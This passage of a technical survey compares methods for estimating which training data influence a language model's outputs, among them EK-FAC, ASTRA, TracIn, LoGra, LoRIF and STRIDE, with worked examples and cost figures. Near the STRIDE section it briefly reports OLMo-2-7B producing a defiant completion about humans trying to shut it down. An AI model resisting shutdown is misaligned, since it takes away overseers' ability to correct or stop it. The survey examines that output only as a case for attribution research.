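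A small error in the matrix can also account for much of the drop in LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G caused only 3.5% of the matrix error but 72% of the drop. After 1,000 epochs, it caused only 5% of the drop, as the theory would suggest for a model closer to convergence.

The eigenvalue correction is still worthwhile because it avoids 18% to 46% of the total loss and requires only one more number per weight and another run over the data. It is unclear whether the other proportions hold for language models, because Hong and colleagues tested no transformers. They also discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value instead of damping, and they didn't test other cutoffs.

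### ASTRA: correcting EK-FAC with an iterative solver

More computation can't remove EK-FAC's errors, because they come from its assumptions. LiSSA doesn't make those assumptions, but it is slow. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA, which multiplies each step of the solver by EK-FAC's inverse:

s ← s − α (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ [(G̃ + λI)s − g(q)]

Here Ĝ is the EK-FAC matrix, and G̃ is the same random-batch estimate of G as in LiSSA. The expression in square brackets is zero on average when s is the exact answer. EK-FAC's errors therefore affect how quickly the solver reaches the answer, but not the answer itself.

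In the earlier example of a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, the correct value was 100, and LiSSA had reached only 64 after 100 steps. If EK-FAC estimates that curvature as 0.02, it gives 50. Starting from 50 with α = 1, ASTRA halves the error at every step, reaching 75, then 87.5, and passing 99 after six steps.

If EK-FAC underestimates a curvature by more than half, α = 1 is too large and the error grows instead of shrinking. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.01 for ASTRA in all four tasks where they compared the solvers' progress, whereas LiSSA needed different values for different tasks. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

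These steps add little time to a search for one query, but they have to be repeated for each query, even when many queries share the training gradients. If each step used 32 sequences, 200 steps would take about as long as computing 10,600 gradients. For 256 queries, the steps would take about as long as computing 2.7 million gradients, more than the 1.95 million needed to search a billion tokens.

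Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC by computing the LDS on two regression tasks, on image classifiers, and on GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2 alone, they fine-tuned 1,000 models. ASTRA scored higher in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the influence scores over several independently trained models often raised it to 0.6.

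The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. The ASTRA figure is an average over several models, so ASTRA may not account for the whole difference. A large gain is still plausible, because EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. For example, it assumes that the derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated.

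Averaging over models also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that a better solver reduces the error in the iHVP, while averaging reduces the error from relying on a single trained model when training could have produced many others.

### Arnoldi iteration: keeping only the sharpest directions

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) instead find the few directions in which the Hessian has the largest curvature and ignore all the others. They used this method on the 300-million-parameter image classifiers mentioned above.

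Their method, Arnoldi iteration, starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the sharpest directions. After each one, the method subtracts the components that lie along earlier vectors, so that every new vector is perpendicular to the rest. After 200 multiplications, the Hessian restricted to these vectors is a 200-by-200 matrix, which is easy to diagonalize. Its largest eigenvalues approximate those of the full Hessian. If e₁, e₂, … are the corresponding directions and λ₁, λ₂, … their curvatures, the influence score is approximately

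I(z, q) ≈ Σᵢ (eᵢ · g(q)) (eᵢ · g(z)) / λᵢ

The sum covers only the directions kept, often between 10 and 100. Each training example then contributes one number per direction, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming the full gradient. Finding the directions for the largest image classifier took 15 hours on one four-core TPU, a Google processor for machine learning. Each direction has one entry per model parameter, though, so storing 100 of them for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 1.6 terabytes.

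Discarding the flat directions works only if the gradients lie mostly along the sharp ones, because the inverse Hessian gives flat directions the most weight. Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 100 and another 0.01. If both gradients have a component of 1 along each direction, the sharp direction adds 0.01 to the score and the flat one adds 100. If their components along the flat direction are only 0.01, that direction also adds 0.01.

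Schioppa and colleagues cite evidence that training updates do so. They also point out that flat directions are the hardest to estimate, because noise in the Hessian produces an error with variance proportional to 1/λᵢ² in each direction. A flat direction may therefore add more noise than information.

They tested their scores on finding mislabeled examples, where curvature may not matter much. On one small image classifier, random projections that ignored curvature did slightly better than Arnoldi iteration.

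Retraining experiments suggest that the flat directions matter. On two small image tasks, Wang and colleagues restricted their iHVPs to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS fell substantially when they kept only the sharp directions. They used very light damping (λ = 0.0001), which gives flat directions more weight than heavier damping would.

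Schioppa and colleagues found Arnoldi iteration 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than LiSSA. But *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* reports that, in tests on a small language model, Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC.

### TracIn: adding up gradient products during training

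TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by estimating how much the loss on the query fell whenever the model trained on an example. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if that example were missing.

When training takes a step on example z with step size η, the parameters change by −η g(z). For a small step, the query's loss therefore falls by about η g(q) · g(z). Adding this up over every step that used z would give its total contribution, but it would require the parameters from each of those steps. In practice, TracIn uses k checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

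TracIn(z, q) = η₁ g₁(q) · g₁(z) + … + ηₖ gₖ(q) · gₖ(z)

Here gᵢ is a gradient at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the step size at that checkpoint. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, with a constant step size and one visit to each example between consecutive checkpoints.

On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps. The choice of checkpoints matters more than the error in these predictions. They recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the gradients become tiny once training converges. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the final checkpoint did.

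The five-number example shows that the two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose training moves θ from 0 toward the mean of 4, with checkpoints at θ = 1 and θ = 4, and the query is again 9. At θ = 1, the gradients of the training example 3 and the query are −2 and −8, so their product is 16. At θ = 4, the gradients are 1 and −5, so the product is −5. With equal step sizes of 1, the TracIn score is 11, which means the 3 helped, whereas its influence score is −5, which means it hurts. Early in training, the 3 raised θ toward 9, but in the finished model it lowers the mean.

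Garima and colleagues consider TracIn's measure more useful than the effect of removing an example when a dataset contains duplicates. Deleting one of two identical examples may change almost nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal, whereas TracIn assigns influence to both. But TracIn's scores don't measure the effect of removal, and in Wang and colleagues' retraining tests, TracIn generally had a lower LDS than ASTRA.

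With k checkpoints, TracIn computes k gradients for every training example, so ten checkpoints take ten times as long as one. It also requires access to those checkpoints, but Schioppa and colleagues note that developers who release a model usually provide only the final one.

Unrolled differentiation methods also follow the course of training, but they account for curvature. One of them, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs an iHVP for every segment. Wang and colleagues found that computing these iHVPs with ASTRA instead of EK-FAC usually improved SOURCE's LDS too.

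### The local Bayesian influence function

The most recent of these replacements uses random changes to the parameters instead of a matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (ICLR 2026) measures the loss of many slightly altered versions of the trained model on both the training example and the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on the example should lower the loss on the query.

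The altered parameters w come from a probability distribution centered near the trained parameters θ*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−[L(z₁, w) + … + L(zₙ, w)] − (γ/2) ‖w − θ*‖²)

Parameters that fit the training data well are more likely, and the last term keeps w close to θ*. Giving example z more weight makes parameters with a high loss on z less likely. Differentiating the average loss on the query with respect to that weight gives −Cov(L(z, w), L(q, w)), the negative of the covariance between the two losses. Without the minus sign, to match the convention that positive scores mean helpful examples, the score is

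BIF(z, q) = Cov(L(z, w), L(q, w))

If the losses were linear in w and the distribution were Gaussian, this covariance would equal g(q)ᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹g(z), which is the influence score with damping γ/n, divided by n. For real models, the covariance also depends on how the losses curve.

In the five-number example with γ = 0, the distribution is a Gaussian centered at 4 with variance 1/5. The covariance between the losses on 10 and 9 is 6.02. The ordinary influence score of 30, divided by n = 5, gives 6, and the curvature of the two losses adds 0.02. Deleting the number 10 would raise the query's loss by 8.6, so the Bayesian score underestimates the effect of deletion almost as much as the ordinary one.

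For a neural network, the covariance has to be estimated from samples. The paper uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with random noise added at each step and a pull back toward θ*. Each sample requires a forward pass over all the candidate training examples and all the queries. The method fits no matrix and works with any differentiable model, whereas EK-FAC as commonly implemented handles only linear and convolutional layers. The same samples also give a score for every pair of tokens. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, these scores linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

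The faster method depends mostly on the number of training examples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares the Bayesian method with EK-FAC on Pythia, a family of open language models, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. With 2,000 draws, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models and used the same amount of processor memory. But EK-FAC first had to process a million text samples to fit its matrices, which filled 41 GiB of disk space for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It does this fitting only once, so the fitting time per sequence would be lower with more than 400 training sequences.

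Once fitted, EK-FAC would search a billion-token corpus hundreds of times faster than a method that needs 2,000 forward passes per training example. EK-FAC needs only one gradient per example for each batch of queries, and 2,000 forward passes take as long as about 670 gradients if computing a gradient takes as long as three forward passes.

The evidence on the Bayesian method's accuracy is mixed. On ResNet-9, its LDS was close to EK-FAC's, slightly higher when the models were retrained on small datasets and slightly lower on larger ones. EK-FAC ran about five times faster. On a 14-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method scored 0.110, about half of EK-FAC's 0.221. A plain dot product between gradients scored 0.198, so on this task curvature added little even with EK-FAC.

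The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings, which include the step size, the strength of the pull toward θ*, and the weight given to the training loss. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models and predicts that better samplers will close it. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* list limitations including a model size of about 3 billion parameters, a scale of 50 million tokens, and the open question of how to choose the sampler's settings.

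## Compressing, storing and replacing training gradients

EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian manageable, but every batch of queries still requires a gradient for each candidate training example. Researchers can skip candidates that look irrelevant, answer more queries in each pass over the data, or compress the gradients enough to store them. Several recent methods compute no training gradients when a query arrives.

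### Filtering and batching

The simplest way to save work is to compute gradients only for training examples that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues selected these examples with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure in text search. It counts how often the query's words occur in a document and gives rare words more weight, usually the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. TF-IDF doesn't use the model, so it can score a whole corpus quickly, and gradients are then needed only for the top-scoring documents.

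Choe and colleagues warn that such a filter can miss influential sequences related to the query in meaning but sharing few words with it. This problem may be worst for large models, since the largest model's top sequence in the shutdown example matched the query in theme.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how much word overlap differs from influence. For each of 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country a college is in, they retrieved ten passages from the full training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, a test they call a tail-patch. Passages chosen with BM25, a search formula that builds on TF-IDF, raised the probability by 0.83 percentage points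 on average, compared with 2.11 points for passages chosen with TrackStar, their gradient-based method.

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten included one for 84.5% of prompts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The passages that affect the model most therefore often don't contain the answer. A filter keeps far more than ten passages, so it probably loses less than this gap suggests.

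Query batching lets many queries share one pass over the training gradients without the risk of missing candidates. Each layer's part of a solved query is a matrix with one entry per weight. To fit more solved queries in memory, Grosse and colleagues approximate this matrix as the sum of 32 terms, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this takes 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. A solved query for an 8-billion-parameter model would shrink from 16 GB to less than 200 MB. Later queries would still need another pass over the training gradients, so Chang and colleagues store compressed training gradients instead.

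### Random projection and TRAK

Gradient projection multiplies a gradient with p entries by a matrix P with k rows, which leaves k numbers to store. If the entries of P are random, with mean zero and variance 1/k, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. The typical error is about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' norms, so halving it requires four times as much storage. With k = 4,096, the error is about 1.6% of that product. Closely aligned gradients are still easy to identify at that level of error, but two gradients with a cosine of 0.01 are hard to tell from unrelated ones.

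TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, computes influence scores from projected gradients:

I(z, q) ≈ (P g(q))ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g(z))

The matrix to invert is now k × k, so for k = 4,096 it has about 17 million entries and can be inverted easily. TRAK estimates this matrix by summing the outer product of each projected training gradient with itself. Once the projected training gradients are stored on disk, a new query only requires computing the query's own gradient.

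For large models, the projection becomes the bottleneck. Choe and colleagues calculate that P would take 128 TB for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions. TRAK's software avoids storing P, but it still has to form each full gradient first, which takes 32 GB at four bytes per number. Multiplying by P also usually takes more computation than the backward pass that produced the gradient. When Choe and colleagues ran TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB A100.

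TRAK also did badly when Chang and colleagues gave it more candidates to search. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the queried fact. A perfect score is 1. TRAK's score fell from 0.401 with about 300 candidates per query to 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this mainly to the output function whose gradient TRAK uses and to TRAK's failure to correct for gradient length. TrackStar also projects its gradients but scored 0.365 on the same 19.6 million sentences.

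### LoGra: projecting before forming the gradient

Choe and colleagues' LoGra method avoids both the huge projection matrix and the full gradient. Like K-FAC, it relies on the fact that a linear layer's gradient for a sequence is the sum over tokens of d aᵀ, where d is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output and a is the layer's input.

LoGra uses two small matrices, P_in and P_out. It multiplies each input a by P_in during the forward pass and each d by P_out during the backward pass, and only then multiplies the two shortened vectors together and adds up the results:

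Σₜ (P_out dₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ = P_out (Σₜ dₜaₜᵀ) P_inᵀ

The right-hand side is the result of forming the full gradient first and then projecting it from both sides. For example, let a = (1, 2), d = (3, 1), P_in = (1, −1) and P_out = (1, 1). Projection shortens a to −1 and d to 4, and their product is −4. The full gradient has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Adding the rows gives (4, 8), and subtracting the second entry from the first also gives −4.

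In Kronecker notation, the projection matrix is P_in ⊗ P_out, which never has to be written out. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, shortening each side to 64 numbers gives a 64-by-64 projected gradient with 4,096 entries. An ordinary projection matrix for this layer would have 275 billion entries, while P_in and P_out together have 1.3 million. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues say this reduces the size of the projection matrices from 128 TB to about 1 GB.

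LoGra takes little code to implement. It adds a side path to each layer that multiplies the layer's input by P_in, then by a 64-by-64 matrix of zeros, then by the transpose of P_out. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged. The gradient with respect to the matrix of zeros is exactly the projected gradient, so ordinary automatic differentiation computes it.

The matrices P_in and P_out can be random, or they can keep the directions where K-FAC estimates the highest curvature. Choe and colleagues argue that keeping only high-curvature directions resembles damping, which already shrinks the contribution of low-curvature ones. The curvature-based choice worked better than the random one on two image benchmarks but relatively poorly on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for larger language models.

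### LoGra's speed, storage and accuracy

Choe and colleagues timed LoGra in the same test as EK-FAC, on one A100 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of web text.

| Method | Training sequences × queries per batch | Sequence–query pairs per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 × 4 | 12.2 | 89 GB |
| LoGra | 256 × 4 | 1,600 | 3.5 TB |
| LoGra | 256 × 256 | 79,004 | 3.5 TB |

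At its fastest, LoGra compares about 6,500 times as many pairs of queries and training sequences per second as EK-FAC, but much of that difference comes from the number of queries it handles at once. With four queries at a time, LoGra is 131 times faster than EK-FAC. With 256, it is another 49 times faster, even though it gets through fewer training sequences per second (about 310 instead of 400). Loading the stored gradients takes most of the time, and comparing each one with more queries adds little.

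At its top speed, LoGra would score 256 queries against the billion tokens in about 1.8 hours, compared with an estimated 11,300 hours for EK-FAC. But LoGra first has to compute and store the projected gradients, which takes about 59 hours at the measured 4,696 tokens per second. If EK-FAC could handle all 256 queries in one pass by compressing them, it would need about 177 hours, and LoGra would be only about three times faster for the first large batch. LoGra's main advantage is that later queries take an hour or two instead of another full pass.

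Storage is inexpensive at this scale. Storing 3.5 TB costs about $77 a month at the $0.03 per terabyte-hour that Choe and colleagues quote, while the 59 hours of processor time cost about $240. But the index grows in proportion to the corpus, and would reach 52 petabytes for the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 was trained on.

To check LoGra's accuracy, Choe and colleagues retrained small models on three benchmarks, up to 1,800 times. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and noticeably better than TRAK and a plain gradient dot product. They attribute its performance to using more dimensions than TRAK can, and to computing the curvature directly in the projected space instead of relying on K-FAC's assumptions.

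LoGra loses more accuracy the more it compresses the gradients. *LoRIF* reports an LDS of 0.394 for EK-FAC on GPT-2. LoGra scored 0.312 when it stored one number for every 64 weights, 0.214 for every 256, and 0.137 for every 1,024. Its index for the 8-billion-parameter model holds about 900,000 numbers per sequence, or one for roughly every 9,000 parameters. Choe and colleagues judged the results for that model by reading the retrieved text, so the small loss on their benchmarks may not carry over to it.

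### TrackStar: searching a whole pretraining set

TrackStar applies the same two-sided projection to a complete pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on English C4, which is web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For the largest model, they scored all 5,415 prompts against every passage.

For each passage, TrackStar computes the gradient with respect to all parameters except the token embeddings. It divides each entry by the optimizer's estimate from training of that parameter's typical gradient size, so that a few parameters with very large gradients don't dominate. It then projects the gradient to 65,536 numbers and multiplies it by the inverse square root of a curvature matrix. Queries go through the same steps, so the dot product of a query and a passage includes the full inverse. The matrix is computed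 partly from query gradients, which reduces the weight of features that all the prompts share, such as their wording template. Finally, TrackStar scales every vector to unit length.

The index for the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 87 TB, about 0.5 TB per billion tokens, a seventh of what LoGra used in Choe and colleagues' test. Reading it once from a single drive at 7 GB per second would take about 3.5 hours, so a search of this size requires either many drives or hours of waiting.

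The smaller index may limit accuracy. For the two smaller models, results began to level off at around 65,536 dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were still improving at that size, but Chang and colleagues went no higher because of memory limits. They also suggest that tracing facts may need unusually many dimensions, because the gradients have to distinguish very many people, places and things.

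### LoRIF: storing each gradient as a column and a row

More dimensions improve accuracy but require more storage and a larger curvature matrix. *LoRIF*, which appeared in January 2026, reduces both.

After LoGra's projection, each layer's gradient is a matrix with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. LoRIF approximates this matrix as the product of one column and one row, and stores their d₁ + d₂ numbers. The larger layers of GPT-2 connect vectors of 768 and 3,072 numbers. If the projection shortens each side by a factor of four, LoRIF stores 960 numbers per layer instead of 192 × 768 = 147,456. It can also store several column–row pairs for a closer approximation if there is enough storage space.

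A single pair is a crude approximation, capturing only 30% to 38% of the projected gradient's squared length on GPT-2. But it leaves room to store more dimensions, and in the experiments, this worked better than using the same storage for more pairs.

The curvature matrix for a layer with 147,456 dimensions would need more than 80 GB. LoRIF instead finds the r directions with the highest curvature and treats the curvature in all other directions as zero. With damping λ, the inverse divides by the curvature plus λ in those r directions and by λ alone in the others. The low-curvature directions therefore still count toward the score, whereas Arnoldi iteration drops them.

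The paper compares these methods on GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries. Computing the LDS required training 500 models, five on each of 100 random halves of the data.

| Method | Storage (GiB) | Time for all queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoGra | 575 | 211 s | 0.312 |
| TrackStar | 575 | 241 s | 0.262 |
| LoRIF | 511 | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGra | 144 | 56 s | 0.214 |
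| TrackStar | 144 | 65 s | 0.180 |
| LoRIF | 17 | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoGra | 36 | 16 s | 0.137 |
| TrackStar | 36 | 18 s | 0.134 |
| LoRIF | 4.1 | 2.9 s | 0.139 |

With smaller indexes, LoRIF reaches about the same LDS as LoGra using roughly a ninth of the storage. With the largest index, it is more accurate than LoGra but slower, and building that index took six hours instead of 37 minutes. None of the compressed methods matches EK-FAC. TrackStar has the lowest LDS at each size, though Chang and colleagues designed it to trace facts, not to predict the results of retraining.

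For larger models, the paper uses a version of the tail-patch test that takes one training step on all the retrieved examples together. On OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGra's 1,639 GiB index took 782 seconds to process 1,000 queries and scored 0.546%. An 81 GiB LoRIF index took 36 seconds and scored slightly lower, at 0.495%, while a 647 GiB one took 470 seconds and scored 0.986%. On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.262% with a 334 GiB index and LoGra scored 0.177% with a 1,815 GiB index.

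These query times exclude the time needed to build the index. Building it for Apertus-70B took 186 hours on two H200 processors with LoRIF and 180 hours with LoGra, almost all spent computing gradients. Both runs used examples truncated to at most 512 tokens. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would take at least 190,000 processor-hours.

### Encoders that learn to predict influence

An encoder is a small model that turns a text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Comparing embeddings is much faster than comparing gradients, but ordinary encoders capture similarity of meaning rather than influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder, AirRep, on the results of actual fine-tuning runs.

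They drew 100,000 training examples, made 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples, fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter language model on each subset, and recorded its loss on 10,000 held-out examples. They did this 100 times, and the resulting 10,000 fine-tuning runs show which subsets help with which held-out examples. They then trained the encoder, which has 30 million parameters, to predict which of two subsets would help a given example more. They left out pairs with nearly equal results, since the difference could be noise from training.

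To score a whole subset of examples, AirRep takes a weighted average of their embeddings, giving the most weight to those whose dot product with the query's embedding is largest in absolute value. A few relevant examples can therefore outweigh many irrelevant ones.

On four fine-tuning datasets that the encoder had not seen, AirRep's average LDS was 0.262, compared with 0.185 for LoGra. AirRep was also about 80 times faster and stored only 384 numbers per example, about a fiftieth of the storage LoGra needed. But nearly all of its lead in LDS came from two of the datasets; on the other two, the scores differed by less than 0.015. With a plain average instead of the weighted one, AirRep's LDS was 0.198, so most of its advantage over LoGra depends on the weighting, which helps to predict the effect of a group of examples. A search for individual examples uses only the embeddings, although Sun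 and colleagues report that training with the weighting improved the embeddings too.

Sun and colleagues estimate that AirRep becomes faster overall than LoGra after about 475,000 examples, when both have used 5.6 processor-hours. The estimate is for an encoder trained on about 100,000 examples, which matches a small version of LoGra. The full encoder used 100 times as many, so it would take far longer to become faster overall if a researcher had to train it again for each task. Reusing it may be possible, because the encoder trained on the 500-million-parameter model also worked well for models with up to 7 billion parameters. All of these tests concern fine-tuning, not pretraining.

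*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids the fine-tuning runs by training an encoder to reproduce rankings based on gradients. It computes gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, using only LoRA adapters, the small matrices that many developers train instead of the full model. The target ranking uses the cosine between these gradients, with no Hessian. The encoder therefore learns to approximate a simplified influence score, including its errors.

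With a 4-billion-parameter target model, Influcoder scored examples 35 times faster than LoGra. It was still 18 times faster when LoGra used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as a substitute. Including set-up time, Influcoder took less total time than this smaller version of LoGra after about 25,000 examples.

One test was to find 66 toxic conversations among 10,000. Influcoder took 126 seconds after 247 seconds of set-up, while LESS, a method that compares adapter gradients directly, took 4,801 seconds. Influcoder scored 0.646 and LESS scored 0.659 on a measure of precision where 1 is perfect. The same kind of encoder without this training scored 0.544, so much of the performance came from ordinary similarity of meaning. Kachler and colleagues warn that accuracy drops significantly on data unlike the training sample. A researcher who doesn't know what kind of example to look for is better off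 with LoGra.

### STRIDE: recovering a few influential examples from many subsets

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, also learn about subsets of the training data, but they don't train a separate model on each one. For every subset k, they train a small "steering operator" that shifts the original model's outputs:

õₖ(x) = o(x) + B(h(x)) aₖ

Here o(x) contains the model's scores for each possible next token, h(x) is one of its internal layers, B is a small network that all subsets share, and aₖ is a matrix specific to subset k. The training objective favors operators that improve predictions on their own subset and leave predictions on other examples unchanged. Another term encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

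When a query arrives, STRIDE applies every operator and records how much each one lowers the query's loss. It then looks for a few training examples that could explain the pattern. If the loss falls sharply for subsets 2, 5 and 9 and hardly at all for the others, an example that belongs to exactly those three subsets is a likely source. Formally, STRIDE chooses the scores w that minimize

½ ‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

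where y lists the measured changes and M records which examples belong to which subsets. The last term favors solutions in which most scores are exactly zero. Here λ controls the strength of that preference and has nothing to do with damping.

In the largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets of about 11.4 million examples. If only around 50 examples matter for a query, sparse recovery theory suggests that about 600 measurements are enough, up to a constant factor. This guarantee assumes that the effects of examples are additive and that the operators' responses are accurate. Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the training objective uses no retrained models. Each operator imitates the effect they expect from training on the subset.

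Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four pretrained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179, compared with 0.113 to 0.127 for LoGra. An ordinary text encoder scored between 0.101 and 0.128, about as well as LoGra. All of these scores are low. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, and they estimated from partial runs that LoGra would take 52 hours and AirRep 116.

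Some individual results are also hard to interpret. When OLMo-2-7B completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, the text STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown. That text may have affected the model's choice of words, but it does little to explain why the answer was defiant.

### Steerling: retrieving similar text

Guide Labs designed its language model Steerling-8B to link each output to human-readable concepts and to similar training text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) retrieve similar passages instead of estimating influence, because they consider the required Hessian inverse intractable at their scale.

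The index covers 1.5 trillion tokens, cut into about 11 billion chunks. A separate encoder had already embedded each chunk while labeling it with concepts, so building the index required no further passes over the data. Compression reduces each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the whole index takes 808 GB. At TrackStar's size per passage, the same chunks would need about 2.6 petabytes.

To trace an output, the system averages Steerling's internal representation over a chunk of the output. A small trained network converts this average into the encoder's format, and a search returns the nearest chunks. The search covers only a fraction of the index, which it reads from disk.

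In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the original chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This measures how much information the compression preserves, not whether the retrieved text influenced the model. Madsen and colleagues describe their method as a scalable proxy for influence and say it doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example.

The evidence for similarity as a proxy is mixed. Ordinary text embeddings did about as well as LoGra in Dagli and colleagues' pretraining tests, but embeddings from the same family had an LDS below 0.02 on three of four datasets in Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. *LoRIF* reports an LDS of only 0.010 on GPT-2 for similarity between the model's internal representations.

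The training gradients would be a bigger obstacle at this scale than the Hessian inverse. At the speed Choe and colleagues measured for LoGra on a model of similar size, a pass over 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 89,000 A100 hours. That would cost about $355,000 at their price, not including storage.

### Bergson and dattri-LLM

Two software libraries from 2026 make the gradient-based methods easier to run on large models. Bergson collects full or projected gradients into a store that later queries can reuse, spreads the work over several processors, and connects to the widely used Hugging Face training software. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has similar functions and also chooses the fastest way to do each calculation.

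The choice is between forming a layer's gradient and keeping its factors, the vectors a and d for each token. Both give exactly the same dot products. From the factors, the dot product of two gradients is

Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(dₜ · d′ₛ)

where the primes mark the second sequence. Take the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, and sequences of 512 tokens. To compare one sequence with one query, using the factors takes about a thirteenth as many operations as forming both gradients. To compare 256 sequences with 256 queries, forming the gradients takes about a sixteenth as many, because each gradient serves 256 comparisons. dattri-LLM estimates the number of operations for every layer and picks the smaller.

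Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with Bergson, LoGra's software and Kronfluence, a library for EK-FAC, on four H200 processors using Qwen language models with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. On average, dattri-LLM processed data 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library in each configuration, and it ran several attribution methods on the 110-billion-parameter model. Each run covered only 512 training sequences, so these figures measure processing speed and don't cover storing or searching a full corpus.

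dattri-LLM can also record gradients while a developer trains a model, without changes to the training code. This could save the separate pass over the data for methods such as TracIn, which use gradients from different points in training. An influence function needs every gradient at the final parameters, so it still requires a pass after training ends.

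## Why outliers and mislabeled examples get the highest scores

Outliers and mislabeled examples tend to get large influence scores even when the scores are computed exactly. The score grows in proportion to the length of the training example's gradient, so an example with a long gradient can get a large score, positive or negative, for many queries. Examples that the model fits badly usually have the longest gradients. The inverse Hessian also magnifies any part of a gradient that lies in directions of low curvature, where few other examples constrain the parameters.

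### A line with one outlier

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 2) and the outlier (4, −1). With the loss ½(y − θx)², the best slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 5/25 = 0.2. Without the outlier, the slope would be 1.

Each point's gradient is (θx − y) · x, its prediction error times its input. At θ = 0.2, the gradients are −0.8, −3.2, −3.2 and, for the outlier, 7.2. The Hessian is the average of x², or 6.25, so the score of a point z for a query q is g(q) · g(z) / 6.25. For a given query, only g(z) differs between the four points, so the outlier's score is the largest in magnitude unless the line fits the query perfectly. For the query (3, 3), the scores are 0.92 for (1, 1), 3.69 for each copy of (2, 2), and −8.29 for the outlier. For the query (3, 0), which lies below the fitted line, the outlier is the only helpful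 example.

The outlier's error is 1.8, only slightly more than the 1.6 for (2, 2). Its gradient is long mainly because its input is 4. The outlier has also pulled the line toward itself. On the line that fits the other points, its error would be 5. Sorting the examples by loss would therefore barely separate the outlier from the rest, since its loss is 1.62 and that of (2, 2) is 1.28. Its self-influence of 8.29, however, is five times that of (2, 2).

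Statisticians call a point's share of the total curvature its leverage. Here it is x²/25, which comes to 0.64 for the outlier.

| Point removed | Gradient | Leverage | Predicted change in slope | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.04 | −0.032 | −0.033 |
| (2, 2), one copy | −3.2 | 0.16 | −0.128 | −0.152 |
| (4, −1) | 7.2 | 0.64 | 0.288 | 0.800 |

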